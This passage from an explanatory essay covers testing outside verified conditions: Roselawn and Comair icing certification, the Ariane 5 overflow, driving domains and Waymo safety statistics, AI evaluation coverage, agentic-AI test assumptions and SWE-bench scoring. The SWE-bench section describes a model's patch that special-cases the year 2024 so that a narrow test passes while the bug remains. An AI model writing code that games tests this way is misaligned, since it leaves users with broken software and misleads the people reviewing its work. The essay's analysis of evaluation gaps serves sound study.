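A defender of certification can reply that no test programme has anticipated everything, and that aviation became safe by investigating failures and changing the rules. In the 777 case, for example, investigators found the cause although the evidence had melted, and within the year a procedure based on their work helped Delta's crew recover an engine. The FAA adds that available technology cannot protect some classes of aircraft against the worst icing, so pilots will always need to avoid some weather.

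This is largely right, but it depends on people noticing the warnings and acting on them. Five ATR 42s, a shorter version of the ATR 72, had incidents in severe icing between 1988 and early 1994. ATR's analysis of the 1988 incident attributed the ailerons' behaviour to ice behind the de-icing boots. In 1996 the NTSB listed ATR's failure to pass on what it knew among the probable causes of the Roselawn crash, though it revised the wording after petitions from the parties. The FAA argued that the accident was not foreseeable, because the earlier rolls had begun with a stall. The NTSB thought that firmer action on its 1981 icing recommendations might have prevented the accident.

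Checks added after an accident also tend to address the conditions of that accident. After Roselawn, the FAA had other aircraft with similar boots and controls checked for the effects of an ice ridge. All of them passed, including the Embraer 120, which flew behind the spraying tanker. In January 1997 a Comair Embraer 120 crashed in Michigan, killing all 29 people on board. This time the ice was a thin, rough layer, and the aircraft was flying slowly with its flaps retracted. According to the Flight Safety Foundation (1999), the NTSB's probable causes included the FAA's failure to set adequate certification standards for icing and adequate minimum speeds.

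## Ariane 5 Flight 501: proven software on a new trajectory

Engineers can also take equipment outside its tested range by moving it, unchanged, to a new vehicle. The first Ariane 5, a European satellite launcher, carried guidance software that had flown successfully on the previous model, Ariane 4. On 4 June 1996 the uncrewed rocket veered off course and broke up about half a minute after lift-off from French Guiana, destroying four research satellites. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, puts the loss at about $370 million and the delay to the programme at a year.

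The European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency, CNES, appointed an inquiry board of independent experts to find the cause. Its report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), rests on unusually good evidence. Searchers recovered both guidance units, and investigators could still read their memories. A simulation using the real software and the recorded trajectory reproduced the failure. Few dispute the sequence of events, but people disagree about which mistake to blame.

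### From an oversized number to a lost rocket

The software ran in the inertial reference system, a unit that uses gyroscopes and accelerometers to calculate a rocket's orientation and velocity. The main computer used this information to steer the rocket by swivelling the engine nozzles. Ariane 5 had two inertial reference systems with identical hardware and software, one active and one on standby.

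Each unit calculated a quantity called horizontal bias, which is related to the rocket's horizontal velocity. The program converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number, which can store very large values, to a 16-bit signed integer. Sixteen bits can form only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 patterns, so the integer can range only from −32,768 to 32,767.

Horizontal velocity built up five times as fast on Ariane 5 as on Ariane 4. Suppose, with invented figures, that horizontal bias rose by 200 a second on Ariane 4 and by 1,000 a second on Ariane 5:

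| Time after lift-off | Ariane 4 | Ariane 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 32 s | 6,400 | 32,000 |
| 33 s | 6,600 | 33,000 (too large to convert) |
| 40 s | 8,000 | – |

On the real flight, the value passed the limit about 30 seconds after lift-off. The rest took less than three seconds:

1. The conversion failed in the standby unit. The program had no instructions for dealing with an error at that point, so the unit followed its general rule for errors and shut down its processor.
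2. About 0.05 seconds later the active unit shut down for the same reason. The main computer could not switch to the standby unit, which had already stopped.
3. The active unit sent out diagnostic data about its own failure. The main computer processed these as flight data and calculated a large steering error that did not exist.
4. To correct it, the computer swung the nozzles to their limits. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, the force of the air tore off the boosters, and the self-destruct system fired.

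### Why the conversion had no protection

The designers knew that such conversions could fail. They had checked every operation in the program that could cause an error and found seven variables at risk. They protected only four, because protection takes processor time and they had set a target of using no more than 80% of the processor's capacity. They left the other three unprotected, including horizontal bias, because they reasoned that each was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

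Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, an article on the lessons of the accident, argue that this analysis was correct for Ariane 4 and wrong only for the new rocket. The Inquiry Board agrees that horizontal bias could not reach the limit on an Ariane 4 trajectory, but it found that nobody had fully analysed what values the variable might take after lift-off. It also found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to study the unprotected variables. If the Board is right, the designers' conclusion about Ariane 4 was true but poorly supported, and each successful Ariane 4 flight made it look better supported.

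Nothing in the source code explained why the variables were unprotected. Several partners had agreed to the decision, but the reasoning was in a large body of project documents where an outside reviewer was unlikely to find it.

### A function with no purpose in flight

The conversion belonged to the alignment function, which the rocket no longer needed. Before launch, this function finds the vertical from gravity and north from the Earth's rotation, assuming that the rocket is standing still. Once the rocket moves, the function treats the motion as sensor error, and its results are meaningless.

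On Ariane 4, the alignment function kept running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, long enough for ground equipment to take back control if controllers halted the countdown in its last few seconds. They could then resume without repeating the full alignment, which takes at least 45 minutes. Controllers used this feature once, in 1989.

Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the function. Its engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. The Board presumes they did so because they thought it unwise to change a program that worked well. On Ariane 5, flight mode began three seconds before the engine ignition command, so the function would have stopped 47 seconds after the command. The conversion failed 36.7 seconds after the command, about ten seconds before the function was due to stop.

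### Testing the unit and the trajectory separately

The supplier tested the inertial reference system rigorously, in physical conditions harsher than those expected on Ariane 5. But nobody tested it with the accelerations of an Ariane 5 flight, because the partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of its specification. Engineers could have run such a test on the ground by putting the unit on a turntable to simulate the rocket's rotation and replacing the accelerometer signals with calculated ones.

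A second opportunity came at the facility where engineers simulated complete flights, including the planned trajectory and many variations on it. The simulations used much of the real equipment, but software models replaced the two inertial units. The project had originally planned to include the real units but dropped this plan in 1992, partly because the test electronics could not reproduce the sensor signals precisely enough and partly because the units were already considered fully qualified.

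The Board accepted these reasons as technically valid but thought the decision risky. It would have preferred a less precise simulation that included the real units, since engineers could check the precision of the guidance by calculation. A model of a unit normally includes only the behaviour the modellers know about, and nobody had realised that the real unit would shut down on this trajectory.

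So each test included either the real unit or the trajectory, but never both. The tests could pass, but they could not expose the fault.

### Correct until the last step

Challenger's O-rings lost their springiness gradually as they cooled, and soot from hot gas on earlier flights had provided a warning. The Ariane software gave no comparable warning. In the invented example, the conversion is still accurate after 32 seconds, when horizontal bias has used 98% of its range, but it fails completely a second later.

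A modest margin in testing would not have helped much either. Suppose engineers had tested the software on trajectories with twice the horizontal velocity of Ariane 4, a far wider margin than the one for spacecraft temperatures. In the example, horizontal bias would have peaked at 16,000, less than half the limit, and the software would have passed. If the variable is proportional to horizontal velocity, any Ariane 4 value above about 6,550, a fifth of the limit, would overflow when multiplied by five for Ariane 5.

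An engineer could have seen the danger by recording the highest value of horizontal bias on an Ariane 4 flight, scaling it up for Ariane 5 and comparing the result with 32,767. Software limits are often easier to find than physical ones, provided someone knows which variable to check. A physical limit, such as that of a seal, cannot be read from a document.

The program could have avoided shutting down by replacing any value above 32,767 with 32,767. If, as the Board says, horizontal bias only indicated how precise the alignment was, a wrong value in flight would probably have done no harm. Le Lann instead describes it as feeding into the steering commands, in which case a wrong value could have mattered. The Board concluded that the error alone did not destroy the rocket, and that the rule to shut the processor down "finally proved fatal".

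### Two units with one design

Shutting down a faulty unit makes sense if the fault is random, such as a broken component. Suppose each unit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking during a flight. If the breakdowns are independent, the chance of losing both is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 1,000,000

Multiplying the two units' failure probabilities is invalid when both contain the same design error and receive nearly the same inputs. An input that stops one will then stop the other, and a third identical unit would have stopped too. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Air Florida Flight 90 also had one, when snow blocked both engines' pressure probes. On Ariane 5 the shared cause was the design rather than outside conditions, and the hardware in both units was working when they shut down.

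The Board traced the shutdown rule to the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures. Engineers had assumed software was correct until shown to be faulty, and the Board wanted them to assume the opposite. It also recommended that sensors should never stop sending their best available estimates.

Le Lann argues that designers who cannot prove a design free of such errors must use backups with different designs. Such backups would help against many programming mistakes, but they might not have saved Flight 501. Two teams working from the same specification, which omitted the Ariane 5 trajectory, could both have decided that 16 bits were enough.

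### What 57 successful launches showed

Furniss reported in *Flight International* in 1996 that the inertial reference system had flown on 57 successful Ariane 4 launches. With no failures in 57 flights, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of 3/57, or about 5% per launch. This is weaker evidence than the word "proven" suggests, and it applies only to launches like those of Ariane 4.

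*Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) examines the practice of using a good service record in place of some testing, and reports that this reasoning led to less testing for Ariane 5. The paper's mathematical model explains why the record did not carry over. Software does not wear out, and the programs being modelled always give the same output for the same sequence of inputs. The model therefore divides all possible input sequences into those the program handles correctly and those it handles incorrectly. The failure rate is how often actual use produces a sequence the program handles incorrectly, so it can change when the use changes.

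On this model, the failure rate can change enormously even when the software does not. The planned Ariane 5 flight was certain to make horizontal bias overflow, which no normal Ariane 4 flight would do. Schäbe and Braband therefore require that the earlier service come from a similar environment, representative of the new use.

They also require the component to be essentially the same, and say that software should usually count as a different component after a bug fix. Ariane 5's engineers could either remove the alignment function and fly a modified program with no service record, or keep it and rely on a record from a different trajectory. Both options called for new tests, though leaving the program alone must have looked more cautious.

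### Was it a failure of specification or of testing?

Jézéquel and Meyer blame the accident on the reuse of a program without a precise statement of its limits. The 16-bit limit on horizontal bias appeared in an obscure part of a document but not in the code. They would have written it into the code as a precondition, a requirement that must hold before a routine runs, and they expect that any competent team would then have checked Ariane 5 against it. They deny that the accident was really a testing error, arguing that nobody can test everything and that the only fully realistic test of a rocket is a launch. ESA had made a similar point just after the accident in *The first Ariane-5 flight did not result in validation* (1996).

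The specification was at fault. *Analogue-digital systems and the modular decomposition of physical behaviour* (2018) points out that checking the software against its specification could never have revealed the problem. Le Lann also thinks the programmers correctly implemented what they had been given. He notes that the rocket would still have been lost if a hardware chip had done the conversion. He blames a failure to establish the rocket's range of horizontal velocities before anyone wrote the software.

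A written precondition helps only if somebody compares it with the real trajectory. An automatic check of the precondition during testing would have found nothing unless the test used Ariane 5's trajectory. During the flight, it would have raised an error, which the failed conversion did anyway. The proposal therefore depends on reviewers noticing the conflict when reading the documents. They might well have noticed it, but the unit's specification did not contain the trajectory they needed.

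The Inquiry Board blamed both the specification and the testing. It said the main reason nobody ran a test using Ariane 5's planned trajectory was that the specification lacked the trajectory data. It also held that if the supplier had run this test, or if it had been part of the acceptance test, "the failure mechanism would have been exposed". Nobody can test everything, but the planned trajectory was the one set of conditions that everybody expected the rocket to meet, and a test engineer could have run it without having heard of horizontal bias. Testing for the fuel ice that caused the British Airways Flight 38 crash, by contrast, would have required picking out one unusual combination of conditions from millions.

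Such a test would have given only a pass or a fail. If the planned trajectory had taken horizontal bias to 32,000, the unit would have passed, but a slightly steeper flight could have destroyed the rocket. The Board therefore recommended including trajectory data in the test requirements and checking the range of every variable in the flight software and the assumptions behind it.

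## Automated driving and declared operating domains for other AI systems

The specification for Ariane 5's guidance unit left out the rocket's flight path. Developers of automated vehicles try to avoid this kind of gap by writing down the conditions in which a vehicle may drive itself, called its operational design domain (ODD). Researchers have proposed similar declarations for chatbots and other AI systems, where the relevant conditions are harder to list.

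### Specifying a domain

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) is the operating conditions under which a driving automation system "is specifically designed to function". It comes from SAE International's J3016 standard, and BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) reproduces it. These conditions can include weather, location, time of day and the type of road or traffic. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that operates only in a defined area, in daylight and at no more than 25 mph.

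ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), an international standard for writing such specifications, separates the ODD from two other sets of conditions. The target operational domain is the setting in which somebody wants to use the vehicle. The current operational domain is the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment. For the factory's pump, the ODD would be the 0 to 40 °C on the label, the target domain would be a year in the unheated shed, and the current domain might be −15 °C on a particular night.

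An ODD for an imaginary town shuttle might look like this. The rain and speed limits are ISO's own illustrations and the rest is invented:

| Condition | Permitted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Region | One mapped district | Everywhere else |
| Roads | Local roads with clear lane markings | Motorways and roadworks |
| Rain and snow | Dry, or light rain below 2.5 mm an hour | Heavier rain, any snow |
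| Speed | Up to 70 km/h when dry, 40 km/h in rain | Anything faster |
| Visibility | At least 100 m | Thick fog, smoke or dust |

The speed limit depends on the rain because a wet road lengthens the stopping distance, which is

d = vt + v² / 2a

where v is the speed, t the delay before braking and a the deceleration. Suppose the delay is half a second and the brakes can slow the shuttle by 6 m/s² on a dry road but only 3 m/s² on a wet one:

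| Speed and surface | Stopping distance |
|---|---|
| 70 km/h, dry | about 41 m |
| 70 km/h, wet | about 73 m |
| 40 km/h, wet | about 26 m |

If a shuttle can detect a pedestrian 60 m away, it can stop in time from 70 km/h on a dry road but not on a wet one. Separate limits on speed and rain would not capture this difference, so ISO requires developers to state how the conditions depend on each other.

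ISO also specifies that a developer who permits a broad category permits everything in it, so "rain" without a numerical limit includes a cloudburst. Likewise, everything inside a permitted zone belongs to the domain unless the developer has excluded it. A school bus letting children off in the mapped district is therefore within the shuttle's domain, even if nobody considered school buses when writing the table.

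ISO acknowledges that no practical operational design domain (ODD) will cover every condition a vehicle may meet where people use it. Declaring a domain also doesn't show that anyone has tested all of it. ISO calls for tests inside the domain, across its boundary and outside it, where the vehicle should not start driving itself. But the standard doesn't cover basic test procedures or set requirements for monitoring conditions during a trip.

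### Detecting the edge of the domain

Under guidance from the University of York, developers should demonstrate that the vehicle drives safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. Unlike the pump, whose owner had to watch the thermometer, a driverless vehicle has to detect on its own that it is leaving those conditions.

The vehicle continually compares its surroundings with its ODD. ISO wants it to forecast a boundary far enough ahead to act. It can then switch to a reduced mode, such as a lower speed, ask a person to take over, or carry out a "minimal risk manoeuvre", such as pulling over and stopping. The options depend on the level of automation. At level 3, a person must be ready to take over on request, whereas a level 4 vehicle must be able to reach safety without help. A level 5 vehicle's domain would have no limits.

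Timing matters because the vehicle keeps moving while its software determines how to respond. One of ISO's examples is an ODD that allows up to two minutes of heavy rain, during which a vehicle at 40 km/h travels 1.3 km. The limit is useful only if the vehicle can drive safely in heavy rain for that distance and then find somewhere to stop.

Visibility is especially difficult to monitor because fog or dirt can impair the sensor that measures it. When a camera detects no pedestrians, the street may be empty or the camera may be missing them. The pilots of Air Florida Flight 90 had a similar problem, since ice had blocked the probes that their thrust gauges relied on. A developer can look for evidence that doesn't depend on recognising pedestrians. For example, if the map places a large building 150 m ahead and the camera can't detect it, visibility is probably below 150 m. This check doesn't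 work on a road without landmarks, and it can't distinguish fog from a dirty lens, although either is a reason to slow down. A second camera on the same roof adds little, because fog that impairs one will probably impair the other. Radar or a weather report is more likely to remain useful.

Even stopping is a "safe state" only within a certain range of operating conditions. A vehicle that stops in fog may be hit from behind, and one that stops at a junction may block an ambulance.

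### Poor visibility, school buses and a power cut

In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving software in about 2.4 million cars after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The agency examined whether the software could detect poor visibility and respond properly. Tesla required drivers to supervise the system, so they were expected to notice hazards that the cameras didn't detect.

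Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had a different problem with school buses. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. Officials in Austin reported further cases, including some after a software update intended as a fix, and in December the company recalled its software. US drivers meet stopped school buses on ordinary streets in good weather, so the cars were at fault within their operating domain, and a sensor that detects when a car is leaving its domain could not have prevented this.

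On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and held up traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for remote staff to confirm what the cars have detected. So many cars sent requests at once that the shared staff could not respond promptly. A test with one car and one dark signal would not have revealed this problem, because it arose when a common cause affected many cars at once, as one had affected both guidance units on Ariane 5.

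### How many miles are enough?

Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND asked in 2016 how far automated vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The rule of three gives a simple version of the answer. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), US roads have had about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. To show with 95% confidence that a vehicle does no worse, a developer needs about

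3 / (1.4 per 100 million) ≈ 214 million miles

without a death, or 273 million if the human rate is 1.1. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 10 to 12 years to cover this distance. In 2016 it was therefore reasonable to doubt that developers could prove the point by driving before they put vehicles into service.

Waymo's commercial fleet had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025 and reached 200 million in February 2026, according to company disclosures cited in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The second 100 million miles took about seven months. At that pace the total would have passed 273 million by about July 2026.

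Reaching that distance is not enough by itself, because the calculation applies only if nobody died. A single death would raise the required distance to more than 300 million miles at either human rate. The national average also includes fast rural roads, where a city taxi service may never drive. Waymo has changed its software along the way, so the total combines miles driven by many versions. Schäbe and Braband would usually treat software as a different component after a bug fix.

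Less serious crashes are common enough to give clearer results. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reviews several comparisons between Waymo's cars and human drivers. Kusano and colleagues found 55% fewer police-reported crashes per mile and 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury over 7.1 million miles. Their later comparison, over 56.7 million miles, found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Teoh and colleagues (2026) compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same areas and years and found 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. An insurance study covering 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for the general driving population. The reductions were 86% and 90% compared with newer cars that had modern driver-assistance systems.

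These results agree across police records and insurance claims, and they are good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on the streets they serve. Comparing the cars with human drivers in the same areas removes the objection that the company chose easy cities, but it doesn't necessarily match the weather or the time of day. If an operator suspends service during a storm, human drivers still crash in that storm, and analysts have to remove those crashes from the human benchmark for a fair comparison.

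The averages also do not establish safety in rare conditions. If one mile in 1,000 were in thick fog, a fleet with 200 million miles would have driven 200,000 miles in fog. Even with no crashes in those miles, the upper bound on the crash rate in fog would be 3/200,000, or 15 crashes per million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* gives a human average of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles in all conditions. A perfect record in fog would therefore not rule out that the cars crash several times as often in fog as the average driver does across all conditions.

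### What crash reports leave out

Only a few operators publish their mileage. For the rest, the public evidence comes largely from crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and crash counts mean little without the distance driven. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that US automated vehicles had about 9.4 reported incidents per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025. Mileage grew about 3.3-fold over the same period, so the number of incidents nearly doubled even though the rate fell by more than 40%.

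The estimate of 5.4 depends on Waymo's assumed share of all automated driving, for which the paper averages two figures, 49% and 68%. The rate would be about 4.3 with a share of 49% and about 7.4 with 68%. It fell in either case, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Jang examines which kinds of crash automated vehicles have, which doesn't require mileage. The study uses a language model to sort the companies' crash descriptions into federal categories and compares 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of human crashes. Turns across the path of oncoming traffic made up a smaller share of the driverless crashes (0.23 to 0.46 times the human share), as did single-vehicle crashes (0.19 to 0.56 times). In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle struck them, while for human drivers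 the two numbers are equal.

The paper also shows that a proxy for crash severity can become unreliable when it is applied to an automated fleet instead of human drivers. Safety researchers often use towing as a sign of serious damage. In Jang's full set of reports, the automated vehicle was the only one towed in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle needed a tow in 159. Jang attributes the difference to fleet operators, who collect any car that can't resume driving itself, even if it has little damage. Injuries have a similar problem because about half of the driverless cars that crashed had nobody inside. In one comparison, someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised their figure to 44%, which removed about 42% of the gap.

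The companies write the crash descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other vehicle, but the language model identified only seven of these from the text. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points for the rear-end result. The study can't show whether automated vehicles crash more or less often than human drivers.

### The domain as part of the claim

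Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that a statement about a system's safety is incomplete without its domain. "This vehicle crashes less often than human drivers" can be tested only if it also specifies where, in what weather and on which roads. On this view, extending the claim to another city makes it a different claim, which requires new evidence.

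An invented example shows what can go wrong without the domain. Suppose company A has 1 crash per million miles in suburbs and 5 in city centres, and company B does better in both, with 0.8 and 4. If A drives 90% of its miles in suburbs and B drives only 20% there, their overall rates are

A: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4

B: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.36

California's disengagement reports record how often the automated system or its test driver ended automated operation. Lin and colleagues object to using them to rank companies, partly because the safer company can appear more than twice as dangerous. Each company chose its own routes and testing strategy, and the state's motor vehicle department didn't intend the reports for comparing companies.

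The paper proposes an "evaluation contract", in which evaluators decide what they want to claim before looking at the available data. They then state what they measured, how many opportunities for failure there were, the conditions of use, how they recorded events and who had access to the records. A contract can't change the fact that the operator usually has both the best data and an interest in a favourable result. Lin and colleagues don't want to exclude operators, since outsiders often can't do the analysis without them, but they recommend open methods and independent replication. Their paper is an argument about method and reports no new safety data. They also say the contract's use outside driving needs further study.

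### Measuring how much of an envelope an evaluation covers

*Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (Hollek, Zargham and Kumar, 2026) applies the idea of an operating envelope to generative AI. The method starts with an ontology, a machine-readable description of the concepts in a subject and how they relate. Subject experts use it to declare who will use the system, what is out of scope and how the system should behave. They break each broad requirement into acceptance criteria that an expert can check against a single response.

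Their example is a public chatbot for a measles outbreak. The requirement is that it must not increase the risk of transmission. One criterion is that the chatbot must ask about vaccination when it doesn't know the person's status. Another is that it must decline questions about other diseases. Experts give more weight to criteria whose failure would do more harm, and coverage is the weighted share that the evaluation has tested:

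coverage = (weight of tested criteria) / (weight of all applicable criteria)

Suppose the vaccination criterion has a weight of 3 and the other two criteria each have a weight of 1. Testing the vaccination criterion and one other gives a coverage of 4/5, or 80%. Testing the other two without the vaccination criterion gives 2/5, or 40%.

Hollek and colleagues report performance separately from coverage, because a chatbot could pass every test while most of its envelope went untested. In their hypothetical example, the tests cover 62% of the envelope. Of the criteria tested, the chatbot passes 71% and fails 22%, and the experts can't decide about the remaining 7%. If all criteria had equal weight, the chatbot would have passed about 44% of the whole envelope (0.62 × 0.71), so someone who saw only the 71% would get a much better impression. The evaluators judge the chatbot unfit to deploy.

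This improves on a bare score, but the coverage figure counts criteria, not conditions of use. A criterion counts as covered after one judged test, even if the verdict is "cannot be determined". One English question about taking the bus could therefore cover the vaccination criterion, and another 1,000 questions in ten languages would not raise the figure. The equivalent for the pump would be ticking off "no visible leak" after a test at 20 °C without recording what happens at −15 °C. The method addresses this problem by requiring an expert to judge whether the evidence was sufficient and by treating the pass rate on individual questions as a sample with a margin of error, but the coverage percentage includes neither safeguard.

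The rule about other diseases resembles the vehicle's duty to stop at the edge of its domain, except that the chatbot refuses to answer instead of pulling over. It also has the same weakness as in the fogged camera example, because the chatbot must decide whether a question is in scope using the medical judgement that is being tested. For example, a parent who writes that a child has a fever and a rash may be describing measles or something else.

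### Finding out which conditions matter

A vehicle's operational design domain can begin with weather and roads because everyone knows they matter. For an AI system in an office, the important conditions may be less obvious. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes how to identify them before choosing a test. Evaluators interview the people who will use, manage or be affected by the system, and study how the work is done. They record the results in a "Context Brief", which lists the intended uses, constraints, uncertainties and evidence needed.

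In their example, a publicly owned rail operator with 1,000 employees wants software to rank applicants for jobs controlling train operations. Recruiters can also ask a chatbot about the candidates. Managers want to know whether the tool saves time or creates rework, whether staff will rely on it too much, and whether it shifts liability to frontline workers. The team turns each concern into something it can define and look for. For overreliance, it might compare how often recruiters depart from the ranking on quiet days and on busy days, though this comparison is not part of the original example.

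When software ranks job applications, the order affects which ones a recruiter reads first, and a recruiter short of time may never reach the bottom of the list. Time pressure is therefore an operating condition, as rain is for a car. A test of the software alone would miss the effect of time pressure, so evaluators have to observe recruiters at work to measure it.

Context specification makes an important omission less likely, since a recruiter may mention a workaround that appears in no manual. But it depends on what participants can foresee. Interviews with Boeing 777 pilots before the Heathrow accident would probably not have revealed ice building up in the fuel pipes. Context specification also doesn't supply a pass mark or a list of limits, and Holmes and colleagues don't claim that it does.

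### Eight assumptions that AI agents strain

An AI agent is a model that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as searching files, running programs or sending messages. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined 240 documented testing practices from 26 documents, mainly from US, UK and NATO sources. They identified eight assumptions behind these practices and explained how agents weaken each one:

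| What testers assume | How an agent can strain the assumption |
|---|---|
| They can divide possible behaviour into classes and test a sample of each | It combines actions into sequences that nobody listed |
| They can specify the inputs when designing a test | It chooses what to search for and read while running |
| The connected tools and services stay the same | Someone adds a tool or another agent after approval |
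| Repeated trials sample one stable process | A small early difference changes every later step |
| Results remain valid until somebody declares a change | Stored memories alter its behaviour without a new software version |
| The objective stays fixed | It divides its goal into smaller ones and reorders them |
| Parts behave the same way after assembly | Each agent receives text that another agent has just written |
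| A human supervisor can understand it and step in | It acts too quickly, or for reasons the supervisor can't see |

An agent that can choose among 20 actions at each of ten steps has 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, possible sequences. Testers have always had to sample from large sets of cases, which works if they can group the cases into classes whose members behave alike. In one of the paper's scenarios, a military planning agent proposes moving two units. One move is routine, but the other leaves the main force without protection an hour before it goes into action. A tester who put both moves in the class "reassign a unit" and checked only the routine one would miss the danger.

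Welch's spacecraft guidelines call for requalification when the design, environment or factory changes, but they don't address memory. An agent that learns from its work may behave differently after a month even though nobody has changed its software. One remedy that Richard and colleagues discuss is to keep a frozen copy of the approved system, give it some of the same tasks as the working one, and compare the results. Evaluators must first run the same system several times on the same task to measure how much its results normally vary.

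The paper states limits on its evidence. It relies on public documents and about a dozen interviews, so it may have missed classified or informal practices. It infers most of the strain on testing methods from how agents work rather than from experiments. The table is therefore better used as a list of questions for testers than as proof that existing tests fail.

Richard and colleagues conclude that current methods can't support a broad claim that such a system is safe, but that narrower claims may be possible as methods mature. One such claim would cover a "bounded mission envelope", in which the developer declares a role and setting for the agent and samples tests from them. They take this idea from automated driving and doubt that it will transfer easily. Developers can list road types, weather and speeds fairly well in advance, but military commanders face opponents who deliberately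 create conditions that nobody listed.

### Can anyone draw a boundary around language?

A sceptic can object that even ordinary conversation has no short list of variables like the shuttle's. Sentences also lack a scale like rainfall's, where tests at 1 and 2 mm an hour give some reason to expect similar behaviour at 1.5 (though fuel ice was most dangerous in the middle of its temperature range). "Is the bus safe during the outbreak?" and "My doctor says the bus is fine, so I can go, right?" ask for nearly the same advice, but the second puts pressure on the chatbot to agree. An evaluator can't calculate how far apart the two questions are or predict the chatbot's answer to one from its answer to the other.

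The usual reply is that people deploy an AI system for a particular purpose, which they can limit even if they can't limit language. This is persuasive when something other than the model enforces the limit. For example, a company can give an agent permission to read a customer database but not to change it. The agent then can't delete a record through that connection, whatever the request, and the company can establish this without listing dangerous sentences. Richard and colleagues describe software that checks each proposed action against written rules and blocks prohibited ones. They caution that a goal in ordinary language is often too vague to turn into such a rule.

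Limiting a system's actions helps less when its words alone can do harm. The measles chatbot can give someone bad advice without access to any database. Its makers can narrow the subject and the audience enough to build a useful set of tests, but people can still phrase their questions however they like. The reply therefore answers the objection for an agent with few permissions and partly answers it for a chatbot that gives advice on one subject, but does not answer it for a general assistant that people use for everything from recipes to legal disputes.

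### What the EU AI Act asks providers to state

The European Union's AI Act (2024) classes many uses of AI in areas such as hiring and critical infrastructure as high-risk. The rail operator's ranking tool would probably count as high-risk. Under Article 13, providers of high-risk systems will have to give deployers instructions that state the system's intended purpose and the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity they have tested it for. They will also have to describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect those levels and, where appropriate, give relevant information about the data used in training and testing.

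Article 15 requires appropriate, consistent accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and providers must declare the accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them. They must also make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from its environment or its interaction with people.

These duties come close to requiring an operating envelope, but neither article calls for anything as specific as the shuttle's table. A provider could report 94% accuracy for a hiring tool and describe the test data in general terms without mentioning that every tester had plenty of time to read the applications. Whether that omission broke the rules could depend on whether time pressure was a "foreseeable" circumstance. The FAA and the NTSB disagreed over much the same question after the Roselawn crash.

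## AI capability scores: passing code tests and estimating task length

The accuracy levels that the EU's AI Act requires providers to declare must come from a test. For AI models this is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Programming benchmarks often count a task as solved if the model's code passes an automatic test, which is an acceptance test in almost the original sense. People then use the scores to judge how a model will do at work that no benchmark contains. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has studied how well code tests predict whether a project would use the code. It also estimates the length of task that a model can complete, and the newest models have reached the end of the range its tasks cover.

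### How SWE-bench scores a solution

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* notes that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI regularly cite their models' results on the benchmark.

Each problem begins with a report of a bug that a human programmer later fixed. Evaluators give the model the report and the project's code from before the fix, and the model writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The evaluators then run the tests that accompany the human fix. The patch passes if the tests that failed because of the bug now succeed and those that already succeeded still do.

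The same small set of tests can accept a bad patch and reject a good one. Suppose a calendar program crashes on 29 February, and the human fix comes with a test that enters 29 February 2024 and checks that the next day is 1 March. If a model's patch adds a special case for 2024, it passes this test, but the program will crash again in 2028. Suppose another test enters 29 February 2023, which doesn't exist, and requires the exact message "Invalid date", although that wording wasn't in the bug report. A correct patch that displays "No such date" fails.

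### Would the maintainers accept the code?

Maintainers of open-source projects decide which proposed changes enter the official version. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches for 95 of the 500 problems. Five AI models, the newest from late 2025, wrote the patches. The maintainers accepted each patch or asked for changes, much as they would in normal work, without being told who or what had written it.

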